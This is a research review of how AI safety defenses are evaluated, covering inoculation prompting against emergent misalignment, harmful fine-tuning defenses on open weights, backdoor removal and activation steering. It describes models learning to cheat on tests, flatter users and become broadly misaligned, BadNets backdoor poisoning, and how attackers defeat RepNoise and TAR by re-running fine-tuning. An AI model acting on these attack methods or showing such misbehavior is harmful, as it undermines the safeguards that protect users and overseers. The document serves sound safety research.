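Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Inoculation Prompting* by training GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on answers that cheat at their tasks, and on unpopular tastes. In all three cases, including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training example made broad misalignment almost disappear when they tested the models without it. The models still showed the narrow behavior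 they had learned from the data.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a later study, reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

The usual explanation is that the prompt leaves the model less to learn. Suppose the model gives probability p to the next token of a training answer. Training pushes that token's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If an instruction to be evil raises p from 0.1 to 0.8, then 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and training changes the model less.

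Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this. They tested cheating on programming tests, a false pattern in restaurant reviews, agreement with users' wrong answers, and abusive replies on Reddit. In four of five cases, prompts that produced more of the bad behavior before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, which used a model without instruction training, none of the prompts had an effect before training, but some still prevented the behavior. Small changes in wording could also make a large difference. In the experiment on agreement with users, where the users' solutions were always correct during training, telling the model to "behave as if" the solution was correct did much more to prevent later agreement with wrong solutions than telling it to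 "respond as if" it was.

### How much any changed prompt can do

Inoculated models may partly tie what they learn to the training prompt, and Grant and colleagues couldn't rule this out. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If this happens, a model tested without the training prompt could look safer even if the prompt's wording had no effect.

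To measure this, they repeated and extended seven earlier experiments, using irrelevant prompts such as a fact about Venus. These prompts strongly suppressed some of what the model learned in an experiment on styles such as writing in French or being playful. They had a moderate effect in the experiments on bad medical advice, insecure code, cheating and abusive replies. In the experiment with Spanish and capital letters, the prompts instead made the habits spread further. The programming-test experiment was inconclusive. For insecure code, training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another was enough to noticeably reduce emergent misalignment.

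They also reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that the model couldn't tie its behavior to one fixed sentence. This removed all of the protection against emergent misalignment on insecure code and most of it on the cheating data. The rewording often brought back wanted behavior too, which suggests that the fixed prompt had suppressed it along with the misalignment.

Riché and Warncke say they can't determine exactly how much of inoculation's benefit comes from the changed prompt, and that the share depends strongly on the experiment. They used fairly small models, with one random seed per result. Rewording a prompt may also weaken real inoculation, so the loss of protection may not be due to conditionalization alone. They believe that when inoculation works well, it works mostly by selectively blocking the bad behavior.

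Another problem is that some inoculation prompts describe everything the model would learn from the data. If the data contain only insecure code and the model is prompted to write insecure code, it may already produce nearly the target output and learn very little. Low misalignment would then result from less learning.

There is also good evidence that the effect is real. Tan and colleagues compared two nearly identical prompts. One told the model that its code often contained subtle errors, and the other said only that users often asked it for code. Only the first prevented emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions did much worse than inoculation in their programming experiment. Grant and colleagues' results with random facts and neutral instructions also support this.

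*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced misalignment more than placebo prompts did, and that part of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the model had only tied its misbehavior to the prompt (conditionalization), testing with the prompt should have fully restored the misbehavior.

The model still writes insecure code without the training prompt, although conditionalization should have suppressed that habit too. This also seems to be evidence against conditionalization, but it may be weak, because a change of prompt could reduce broad misalignment before it reduces insecure coding. The training data contain examples of insecure code, and broad misalignment is a more distant side effect of training on them.

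Even after real inoculation, other prompts can bring out misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions, such as to be as truth-seeking as possible, while models trained on secure code did not. Inoculation worked better when the training answers came from the model itself, but the original training prompt still triggered misalignment.

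### Placebo controls

A placebo run of a defense keeps the extra passes, text or prompt and replaces only the ingredient that is supposed to matter. It works like the placebo in a drug trial, which lacks the active ingredient but gives both groups the same experience of being treated.

| Method | What the placebo run keeps | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | A disturbance of the activations | The most damaging direction, with a random one |
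| Booster | Two extra passes per step | The harmful examples, with harmless ones |
| GR-SAP | A tenth of the training examples | The safety examples, with harmless conversations |
| Self-recognition | The articles and summaries | The correct labels, with random ones |
| Inoculation | A fixed sentence in every prompt | The request for bad behavior, with an unrelated statement |

Huang, Hu and Liu compared Vaccine with a version that uses random noise as the disturbance. The noise version had a harmful-response rate of 56.4% and a task accuracy of 93.8%. Vaccine, at a strength that gave nearly the same accuracy, had a harmful-response rate of 49.0%. Ordinary alignment had a rate of 55.2%, so noise at that strength provided no protection. Stronger noise lowered the rate to 16.6%, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing gets about half right. The noise version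 doesn't need Vaccine's first pass, so the comparison tests whether the direction of the disturbance matters but doesn't control for the extra computation.

Tagade and colleagues ran the self-recognition version and found that training on random labels made later emergent misalignment worse. The correct labels therefore mattered, but random labels may do harm of their own by training the model to give answers unrelated to the question. If a placebo does harm, the real method will look better than it is by comparison.

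Booster is an example of a defense whose placebo is too weak. If the simulated step has length zero, w′ equals w, so the two harmful gradients cancel and only ordinary alignment remains. The harmful-response rate was 31.8% in that test, compared with 8.3% at the default length, which shows that the simulated step matters. But even if the program still makes all three passes, two of them contribute nothing to training, whereas a compute-matched baseline would use them to train on more refusals. A defense can therefore beat the placebo and still do worse than this simpler baseline with the same amount of computation.

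A placebo prompt can also separate the effect of changing the prompt at all from the effect of requesting bad behavior. In an invented example, misalignment is 20% without inoculation, 14% with an irrelevant prompt and 2% with the inoculation prompt. Changing the prompt accounts for 6 of the 18 percentage points of improvement, and requesting bad behavior accounts for the other 12. Several irrelevant prompts are better than one, since Riché and Warncke found that their effects varied.

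### When equal computation is the wrong standard

For a defense that acts during fine-tuning, an undefended run with the same computation may be an unfairly bad baseline. More steps on the customer's data usually erode the model's safety further, at least early on. If a defense takes three passes per step, tripling the length of the undefended run could make the undefended model more harmful and the defense look better. The defended run's computation should therefore be an upper limit for the baseline, which could stop early or use the remaining computation on safety examples.

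Giving both methods equal computation can also be unfair to the defense. Suppose a hospital has 500 refusals that doctors have checked. Getting more would take months, while more computation is easier to get. If ordinary alignment stops improving after a few epochs on those 500 examples, running it longer won't help, but a method that takes three passes per step may get more protection from the same data. A fair comparison here would give both methods the same 500 examples and as much computation as helps them. With 500 refusals, Booster had 26.6% harm and Vaccine had 60.2%, and that difference is more relevant to this hospital than their running times.

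For a company that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers, the cost of each run matters more, and the comparison should hold that cost equal. Inoculation is attractive in this case because it adds only a sentence to each prompt. But the company must know in advance which behavior it wants to prevent, and Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful requests. Comparing only data and computation would miss both drawbacks.

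## Do defenses prevent harm or only delay it?

If researchers stop every run at the same step, a defense that only slows harmful learning can look like one that prevents it. The example below shows invented harmful-response rates for an undefended model and two defended ones. One defense delays the same rise in harmful responses by 300 steps. With the other, the rate starts rising right away but levels off below the undefended model's.

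| Steps | Undefended | Shifted right | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| 200 | 35% | 2% | 8% |
| 300 | 60% | 2% | 10% |
| 400 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 600 | 70% | 60% | 10% |
| 800 | 70% | 70% | 10% |

At step 400, both defenses seem to have cut harm from 70% to 10%. By step 800, the delaying defense makes no difference.

The most direct way to tell prevention from delay is to keep training until harm stops rising. A flat stretch isn't enough to show prevention, since the delayed curve is also flat for its first 300 steps. The run should last several times as long as harm takes to level off in the undefended model.

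Researchers can also count the steps until harm reaches a fixed level, but which defense looks better depends on the level chosen. Harm reaches 10% at step 100 in the undefended model, step 300 in the model with the lower ceiling and step 400 in the delayed model, so the delaying defense looks better. But harm reaches 50% at about step 560 in the delayed model and never reaches it in the model with the lower ceiling. If an 800-step run ends before harm reaches the chosen level, the result is "more than 800 steps", not 800.

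Comparing harm at equal task performance shows whether the defense delays only the harm or also slows learning the task. Suppose that without the defense, a customer's task takes 400 steps to learn, and harm is 70% by then. If the defense delays only the harm, the customer still learns the task in 400 steps, but with 10% harm. Harm at step 800 doesn't matter because training has already stopped. If the defense also delays the task by 300 steps, the customer has to train until step 700, when harm is back at 70%.

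*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines both outcomes formally. Let f(t) be the model's harmfulness after t steps of harmful training, and φ the highest acceptable level. Strong resistance means f(t) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance means f(t) ≤ φ for every t up to the number of steps the attacker has the resources to run. With φ at 15%, the lower ceiling in the table would be strong resistance, while the delay would be weak resistance that lasts until about step 420. An experiment can't establish strong resistance on its own, because it covers only a finite number of steps.

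### BLOCK-EM and continued training

In *BLOCK-EM*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu describe a defense against emergent misalignment that penalizes 20 internal features of the model that appear to drive the misbehavior. The defense worked well for one epoch and then weakened.

They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. Theirs has about 131,000 features and covers layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice until it was broadly misaligned, and noted which features had risen or fallen most. To test whether a feature caused misalignment, they checked whether pushing it in the same direction in the original model produced misaligned answers, and whether pushing it back in the misaligned copy reduced them. They kept the 20 features that did both best without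 making the text incoherent.

Let z be a feature's activation in the model being trained and z₀ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. For a feature that rose with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)².

For a feature that fell, the penalty swaps z and z₀. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the sum of these penalties, averaged over the answer tokens. For a feature that rose, if z₀ is 1.0 and z reaches 1.5, the penalty is 0.25. If z drops to 0.5, the penalty is zero, so it does not discourage moves away from misalignment.

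One epoch on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice took about 92 updates. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time on prompts that Ustaomeroglu and Qu hadn't used to choose the features. With the penalty at λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%. At λ = 100,000 it was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of that incoherence and still reduced misalignment to 3%.

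The same 20 features also worked on other data. Averaged over six domains, a penalty of 13,000 cut misalignment by 93% and lowered performance on the narrow task by only 4%. Penalizing 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, so the choice of features matters.

They then trained for longer, using a constant learning rate that matched the average rate of the one-epoch runs so that the first epoch was roughly comparable. With a penalty of λ = 3,000, misalignment reached about 32% after two epochs, even though one a third as strong had held it to 21% after one epoch. Misalignment also gradually returned under stronger penalties.

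Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for the misbehavior's return. The features might have changed meaning, but the autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations accurately. The later layers, which the penalty doesn't constrain, might have learned to produce the misbehavior, but it returned even when those layers were frozen. They favor the third, that the model learned to use other features at layer 20 that have the same effect.

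Several results support this. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features never came back. Replacing the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it wrote each token removed the misalignment, so the cause lies at or before that layer. A new search found 20 more features that could steer the model, with about 60% of the effect of the first 20. Penalizing a combined set of 100 features kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training. But large sets also tended to reduce learning of the narrow task, so some of that improvement may come from less learning.

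BLOCK-EM therefore seems more likely to delay misalignment than to limit how high it rises, though two epochs are too few to show where it would level off. A customer who needs only one epoch of training could still benefit, if an earlier checkpoint trained without the defense wouldn't do as well.

Wichers and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that inoculation prompting also became less effective in some cases when they trained for more epochs. One possible reason is that the prompt only reduces how much of the unwanted behavior the model learns in each epoch, so further epochs can still teach more of it.

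### Two safeguards for published weights

An attacker who has a model's published weights controls every training setting, including the length of training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two defenses designed for this situation, RepNoise and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). RepNoise's developers had reported that a model defended with it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR suppresses knowledge useful for building weapons, then trains the model against simulated attempts to recover it. Its developers had claimed that it resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

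Qi and colleagues first repeated the original tests with the released models, the developers' code and the same settings. The original code for RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each test five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was about as harmful as an undefended model after the same training.

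They also ran three of the TAR tests five times each. Each test measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gets about 25% right. TAR's developers had reported accuracy near guessing in two of the tests and about 45% in the third. In each test, the highest of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

The original results for both defenses fell within the range of the new ones. They were accurate, but they came from single runs of a process whose outcomes vary widely. If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs, the defense will probably hold in a single test, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Because an attacker can keep the best of several runs, the defense's worst result is the relevant measure of its protection against attacks, while the average is more informative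 for a customer who fine-tunes once.

Both defenses also failed more consistently after another small change, in which Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used one. A slightly different learning-rate schedule had a similar effect on TAR. The format of the test questions could change the result even without further training. An early version of TAR scored close to random guessing in the standard format but above 45% in a chat format, so it had kept more of the knowledge than the original test showed.

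Averages hid some failures too. TAR's main result was a mean over 28 attacks, most of them variations on the same kind of fine-tuning. Two attacks of a different kind largely defeated the safeguard, but together they had only a fourteenth of the weight in the average.

Later work found similar results. In *A Few Steps Further*, all 72 defended runs were more harmful after three epochs of harmful training than at release, although one defense kept harm low on one of the four models. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that four other methods, tested mainly on image models, protected much less when the attack differed from the one their designers had planned for.

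### Steps to a threshold

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, mainly measured how many training steps a model took to score above 60% on the multiple-choice test. They tested models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge, using five learning rates and three random seeds. The table gives average step counts for an ordinary model and three defended ones. ELM, like TAR, is a method for removing knowledge.

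| Model | Score at the start | Lowest learning rate | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 30 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | more than 510 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | more than 510 | 76 | 66 |

(The paper prints 510 for the two longest entries, but those models were still well below 60%, so the runs had evidently reached their limit.)

RepNoise and TAR seem to withstand fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate. At the highest, TAR lasts 66 steps and RepNoise half as long. A claim that TAR withstands 500 steps would therefore be true at one learning rate but overstate its resistance more than sevenfold at the highest.

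At the middle and highest rates, the TAR model still needed about four to seven times as many steps as the undefended model. Part of that difference comes from the TAR model's lower starting score, since it had to gain 31 points and the undefended model only 12. Counting steps only after each model passes the same score would be fairer.

Rosati and colleagues also ended a run when the model broke down, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity. Their own defense, SpecDef, has a count of 10 steps at every learning rate, but the model had collapsed and scored below 20%. Successes and collapses need to be counted separately, because 10 steps would be the worst result in the table if it meant a successful attack.

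SpecDef changes a model's weights so that its answers stay nearly the same but its loss becomes far more sensitive to each update. Training then diverges at ordinary learning rates and makes hardly any progress at very low ones. The multiplier α sets how much more sensitive the loss becomes.

The mathematics behind such methods is easy to misread. A standard result for gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss is

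‖θₜ − θ*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

Here θₜ is the weights after t steps, θ* is the best possible weights, and κ, the condition number, is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. If κ is 1,000, the right-hand side is still 37% of its original value after 1,000 steps. But this is only an upper limit on the distance left, so training can be faster. For example, if all of the error lies in the steepest direction, a single step of the right size can remove it.

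*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to earlier work and derives a lower limit on the remaining loss, which is what a defender needs. The limit depends on κ and on the size of the gradients at every step of the attack. The paper's method, BECON, therefore tries to make the gradients on harmful data small as well. But it does so around the released weights, and training eventually moves the model away from them. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have.

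Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on a broad class of defenses that work by slowing training, including SpecDef. An attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training, and the resources this takes grow only linearly with the size of the model. In their test on a model with 360 million parameters, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters to overcome a multiplier of α = 100,000 and about ten times as many to overcome α = 10 million. A hundredfold increase in the multiplier therefore required the attacker's model to be only about two and a half times larger.

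The theorem doesn't apply to defenses that work differently, such as keeping dangerous material out of the original training data. Rosati and colleagues also distinguish security against attackers from safety when there are no attackers. A customer who wants to keep the safeguards has no reason to work around a defense, so the theorem matters much less in that case.

### When delay is what a defense promises

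Some developers of these defenses never promised to make harmful training impossible. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, calls a defense viable if an attacker needs more training steps than they have the time or computation to run. By that standard, a defense can be viable even if harm eventually returns. Safes are similarly useful even though a burglar with enough time could open them. Qi and colleagues point out that a safe with a TL-15 rating has to withstand an expert with common tools for only 15 minutes, and they accept that increasing the average effort an attack takes can be valuable.

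This is a good reply, and it applies to accidents as well as attacks. A defense that lasts for ten epochs of training fully protects a customer who trains for three. Making attacks harder and more expensive may also deter people with little skill or money, even if it wouldn't stop a government.

But the added work has to be large in absolute terms. In the Booster experiments, one fine-tuning run took about six minutes, so a run ten times as long would take an attacker only about an hour. The comparison with a safe also overstates the protection, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, whereas an attacker who has altered a model once can give copies to anyone.

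A claim of delay should therefore come with a budget, a range of settings and the spread across seeds. Here is an invented example:

We trained the defended and undefended models on harmful data at five learning rates, with five seeds each, for up to 2,000 steps in batches of 32. The undefended model passed 15% harm between steps 80 and 150. The earliest defended run passed it at step 900, and 11 of the 25 defended runs had not passed it when we stopped.

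The run that becomes harmful earliest matters most against an attacker, while the spread across all runs helps a customer judge the risk of a single run. If the defense also slows each step, the budget should be measured in hours of computation. A later experiment would contradict this claim if a model passed 15% at step 200 under the same conditions, but not if all 25 defended models became harmful by step 5,000.

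## Has the same problem appeared in other safety methods?

Simple baselines had undercut reported safety gains in image classification before most of the fine-tuning defenses for language models existed. Similar problems have since come up in research on steering models and on removing backdoors and dangerous knowledge from them.

### Adversarial training of image classifiers

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training protects against this by training the classifier on attacked images. It looks for the weights θ that minimize

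Σ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and ℓ is the loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, researchers usually let δ change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. To find a damaging δ, the training program takes several small steps that increase the loss, and trims the change whenever it goes over the limit. This procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A classifier's robust error is the share of attacked test images it gets wrong.

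Many papers proposed improvements on plain adversarial training. One of the most successful was TRADES, which balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness and had a reported robust error of 43.4%. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tested the plain method throughout training. Its robust error fell to 43.2% soon after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end. Stopping training at the low point would have matched TRADES.

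The TRADES code already stopped training early, one epoch after cutting the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. The two methods were therefore close both when stopped early and when fully trained, and much of TRADES's apparent improvement came from comparing its early-stopped run with a fully trained run of the other method. In language models, early stopping limits a side effect of fine-tuning, but here it improved robustness, which the training was meant to produce.

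They chose these checkpoints by their test scores, which can make a result look better than it is. But when they used 1,000 held-out images to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network, its robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. They also tried four standard remedies for overfitting on this network, each at its best setting. When training ran to the end, robust error with these remedies was between 48.8% and 55.2%, so none worked as well as stopping early.

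Early stopping was only part of the explanation, because even without it, plain adversarial training did better in these experiments than in the original work. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 methods. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256, and only two of the methods stopped training early. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

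Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 in plain adversarial training increased accuracy under a PGD attack from 49.5% to 56.6%. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at that would have had no reason to suspect the setting. The table shows how this affects the comparison with TRADES. Robust accuracy in the table means accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is stronger than PGD.

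| Method | Weight decay | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0002 | 86.1% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.5% | 50.9% |
| Plain | 0.0005 | 86.1% | 52.2% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.0% | 53.8% |

TRADES used the lower weight decay in its original code, and Rice and colleagues used the higher one for plain training. With those settings, plain training scores 1.3 points higher. With equal settings, TRADES is about two points more robust and about two points less accurate on ordinary images, but the choice of weight decay has a larger effect than the choice of method. Pang and colleagues also found that TRADES with the higher weight decay beat the best models on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, so the original settings had made TRADES look weaker than it could be.

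Rice and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding 500,000 training images that an ordinary classifier had labeled. This lowered the best checkpoint's robust error to 40.2%, more than six points below early stopping alone, and was the only addition they tested that clearly improved on early stopping. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used 20 million images from an image generator. Adding generated images largely removed the overfitting that early stopping was needed to prevent. The best checkpoint moved from around epoch 87 of 400 to the end of training, and stopping early made little difference.

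### Backdoor removal and the clean twin

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. In the BadNets attack, for example, the attacker adds a small patch to some images and gives them a wrong label. The trained model works normally except on images with the patch. Defenses try to remove the backdoor with methods such as fine-tuning the model on clean images or pruning suspicious neurons.

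Papers on these defenses report how often the attack still works and how much ordinary accuracy the model lost. Fine-tuning or pruning might have changed the accuracy of any model, though readers usually attribute the loss to removing the backdoor. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, use a control to measure how much accuracy the defense removes when there is essentially no backdoor. They train a second model with the same settings and random seed as the poisoned one, but with essentially no poisoned images, and run the same defense on it. The second model's loss of accuracy is the "tare", named after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

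BackdoorBench, the benchmark they used, doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so their twins were trained with up to ten poisoned images out of 50,000. They accepted a twin only if the attack worked on it less than 5% of the time. These are the results for fine-tuning after a BadNets attack, averaged over 11 seeds. Some of the accuracies are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
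|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 91.65% | 90.64% | 1.01 |
| Twin | 93.71% | 93.58% | 0.13 |

Fine-tuning barely reduced the accuracy of an otherwise identical model that had not been poisoned. Some other defenses reduced the unpoisoned model's accuracy more than the poisoned model's. For example, a defense called SAU lowered accuracy by 2.70 points in the unpoisoned model and 1.39 points in the poisoned one.

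The performance lost to removal can be estimated in two ways. Fine-tuning lowers the poisoned model's score by 1.01 points and the clean model's by 0.13, which leaves a loss of 0.88 points. Comparing the two models after the defense instead gives a loss of 2.94 points. The estimates differ by 2.06 points because the poisoned model was already that far behind before the defense ran. Xu and colleagues argue that the data can't show how much of that earlier gap is due to removal, so they report both figures without correcting either.

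The twin also exposed a problem in the benchmark. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 epochs while gradually lowering the learning rate, which lets the weights settle and raises accuracy. For three of its 16 attacks, WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, the settings file schedules the first cut at epoch 100, when training is over. The attacks' original code used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs without adjusting the schedule, so the learning rate never drops and these models are not fully trained.

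Fine-tuning then makes up for some of the missing training and raises accuracy. On the public leaderboard, models whose accuracy differed by 31 points before fine-tuning ended within 3.5 points of one another. A model that starts below that range gains accuracy from the defense, so its reported accuracy loss is negative.

To confirm the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and kept everything else the same. The last column shows the tare averaged over fine-tuning and two related defenses.

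| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before | Tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | never lowered (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | gradually lowered | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets | gradually lowered (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | never lowered | 91.09% | −2.08 |

In both attacks, whether the reported change was a gain or a loss depended on the learning-rate schedule. On the poisoned WaNet models, correcting the schedule shrank the average reported gain from 3.07 points to 0.25. Training for too few epochs can also inflate the gain. In another toolkit, BackdoorBox, the WaNet run lasts 200 epochs and does lower the learning rate. When Xu and colleagues cut it to 100 epochs, the twin started 8.6 points lower and fine-tuning appeared to add 6.1 points of accuracy. With the full run, fine-tuning barely changed accuracy.

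BackdoorBench's overall rating hides these impossible-looking gains. If ΔA is the drop in attack success and ΔQ is the drop in ordinary accuracy, the rating is

½ [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1].

If a defense cuts attack success by 90 points and raises accuracy by 3, the second maximum is zero and the rating is 0.95, the same as if accuracy hadn't changed. The rating therefore hides the accuracy gain, which would have been a useful warning that something was wrong with the starting model.

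Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose backdoor defenses and found two whose claims that the defense doesn't reduce accuracy depend on the undertrained models. One of them reports that a defense called CGD improved accuracy on WaNet by 3.4%. In a rerun of the paper's code, CGD also raised the accuracy of the twin, which had no backdoor to remove, by 2.43 points. With the corrected schedule, CGD lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.41 points.

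Only two of 48 papers were affected, so the damage to the field was limited. All defenses against a given attack start from the same model, so that model's learning-rate schedule shifts their reported side effects without changing their order much. Correcting the schedule for WaNet changed the order of 3 of 28 pairs of defenses, and none of those three differences was clear across seeds. The schedule can also affect whether a defense works at all. Three defenses removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs when the starting model had trained properly, but in only 15 of 33 when its learning rate had never dropped.

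### Steering with sparse autoencoders

Steering changes what a model writes by editing its internal activations while it runs. Researchers hoped it would be easier to understand than fine-tuning and harder to get around than instructions in a prompt. Much of that hope rested on sparse autoencoders, the tool that BLOCK-EM used to find features behind misalignment. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, one for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds x from that list:

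z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀,

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries in z that aren't zero. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with only a few features. Ideally each feature stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model then looks at the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it. To steer toward the concept, researchers add a multiple of that feature's row of W_dec to the activations.

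*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with simpler ways to get a concept into a model's answers. It used Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

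| Method | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | Trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a single steering direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 |
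| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the labeled feature | 0.165 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the autoencoder. Even the difference in means, which takes one subtraction, did better, though it has the advantage of using 144 labeled examples per concept, while the autoencoder uses none. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues used those examples to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected each concept. The autoencoder then scored 0.157, slightly lower than before, so a lack of labeled data doesn't seem to explain the gap. They partly attribute the gap to the automatic labels, which often describe single words and miss broader ideas.

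*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that a feature that responds to a concept in the input may have little influence on what the model writes. The researchers therefore amplified each feature on a neutral prompt and measured whether words associated with it became more likely. On AxBench, they kept only the features that passed this test.

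| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder, rerun with influential features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement from filtering features, but they measure it against the original AxBench scores. Their own rerun without filtering already scored much higher, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge was inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered average also seems to leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, whereas the rival methods' averages include all concepts. A company that needs to steer toward a particular concept can't choose an easier one.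 In a separate test on word frequency, keeping random subsets of the same number of features brought no significant improvement, so the filter does find features that steer better.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with the topic tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the features that best matched them. On several of the forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA did in AxBench. This supports the idea that poor labels were part of the problem. But prompting improved with the simpler labels too, and stayed ahead. The LoRA result comes from AxBench's original, harder concepts, so a fair test would also train LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics.

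That LoRA result may also be too low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on AxBench's 500 concepts with the 2-billion-parameter model, after choosing the learning rate by steering score. AxBench reports 0.641 for LoRA and 0.731 for prompting on the same model at layer 20. The training or scoring may have differed in other ways. If the figures are comparable, the replies defending autoencoders used a poorly tuned baseline, and fine-tuning may beat prompting on this model.

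Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison with prompting is unfair because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to someone who wants a model to mention baseball, since prompting is available and works. The objection is stronger if the aim is to understand the model. An autoencoder feature that reliably changes the output is evidence about how the model represents a concept. A successful prompt doesn't provide that evidence, and AxBench doesn't measure this benefit. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also criticizes the benchmark for taking its concepts from autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and for sampling test instructions instead of designing them for each concept. But taking the concepts from autoencoder features should, if anything, favor the autoencoder.

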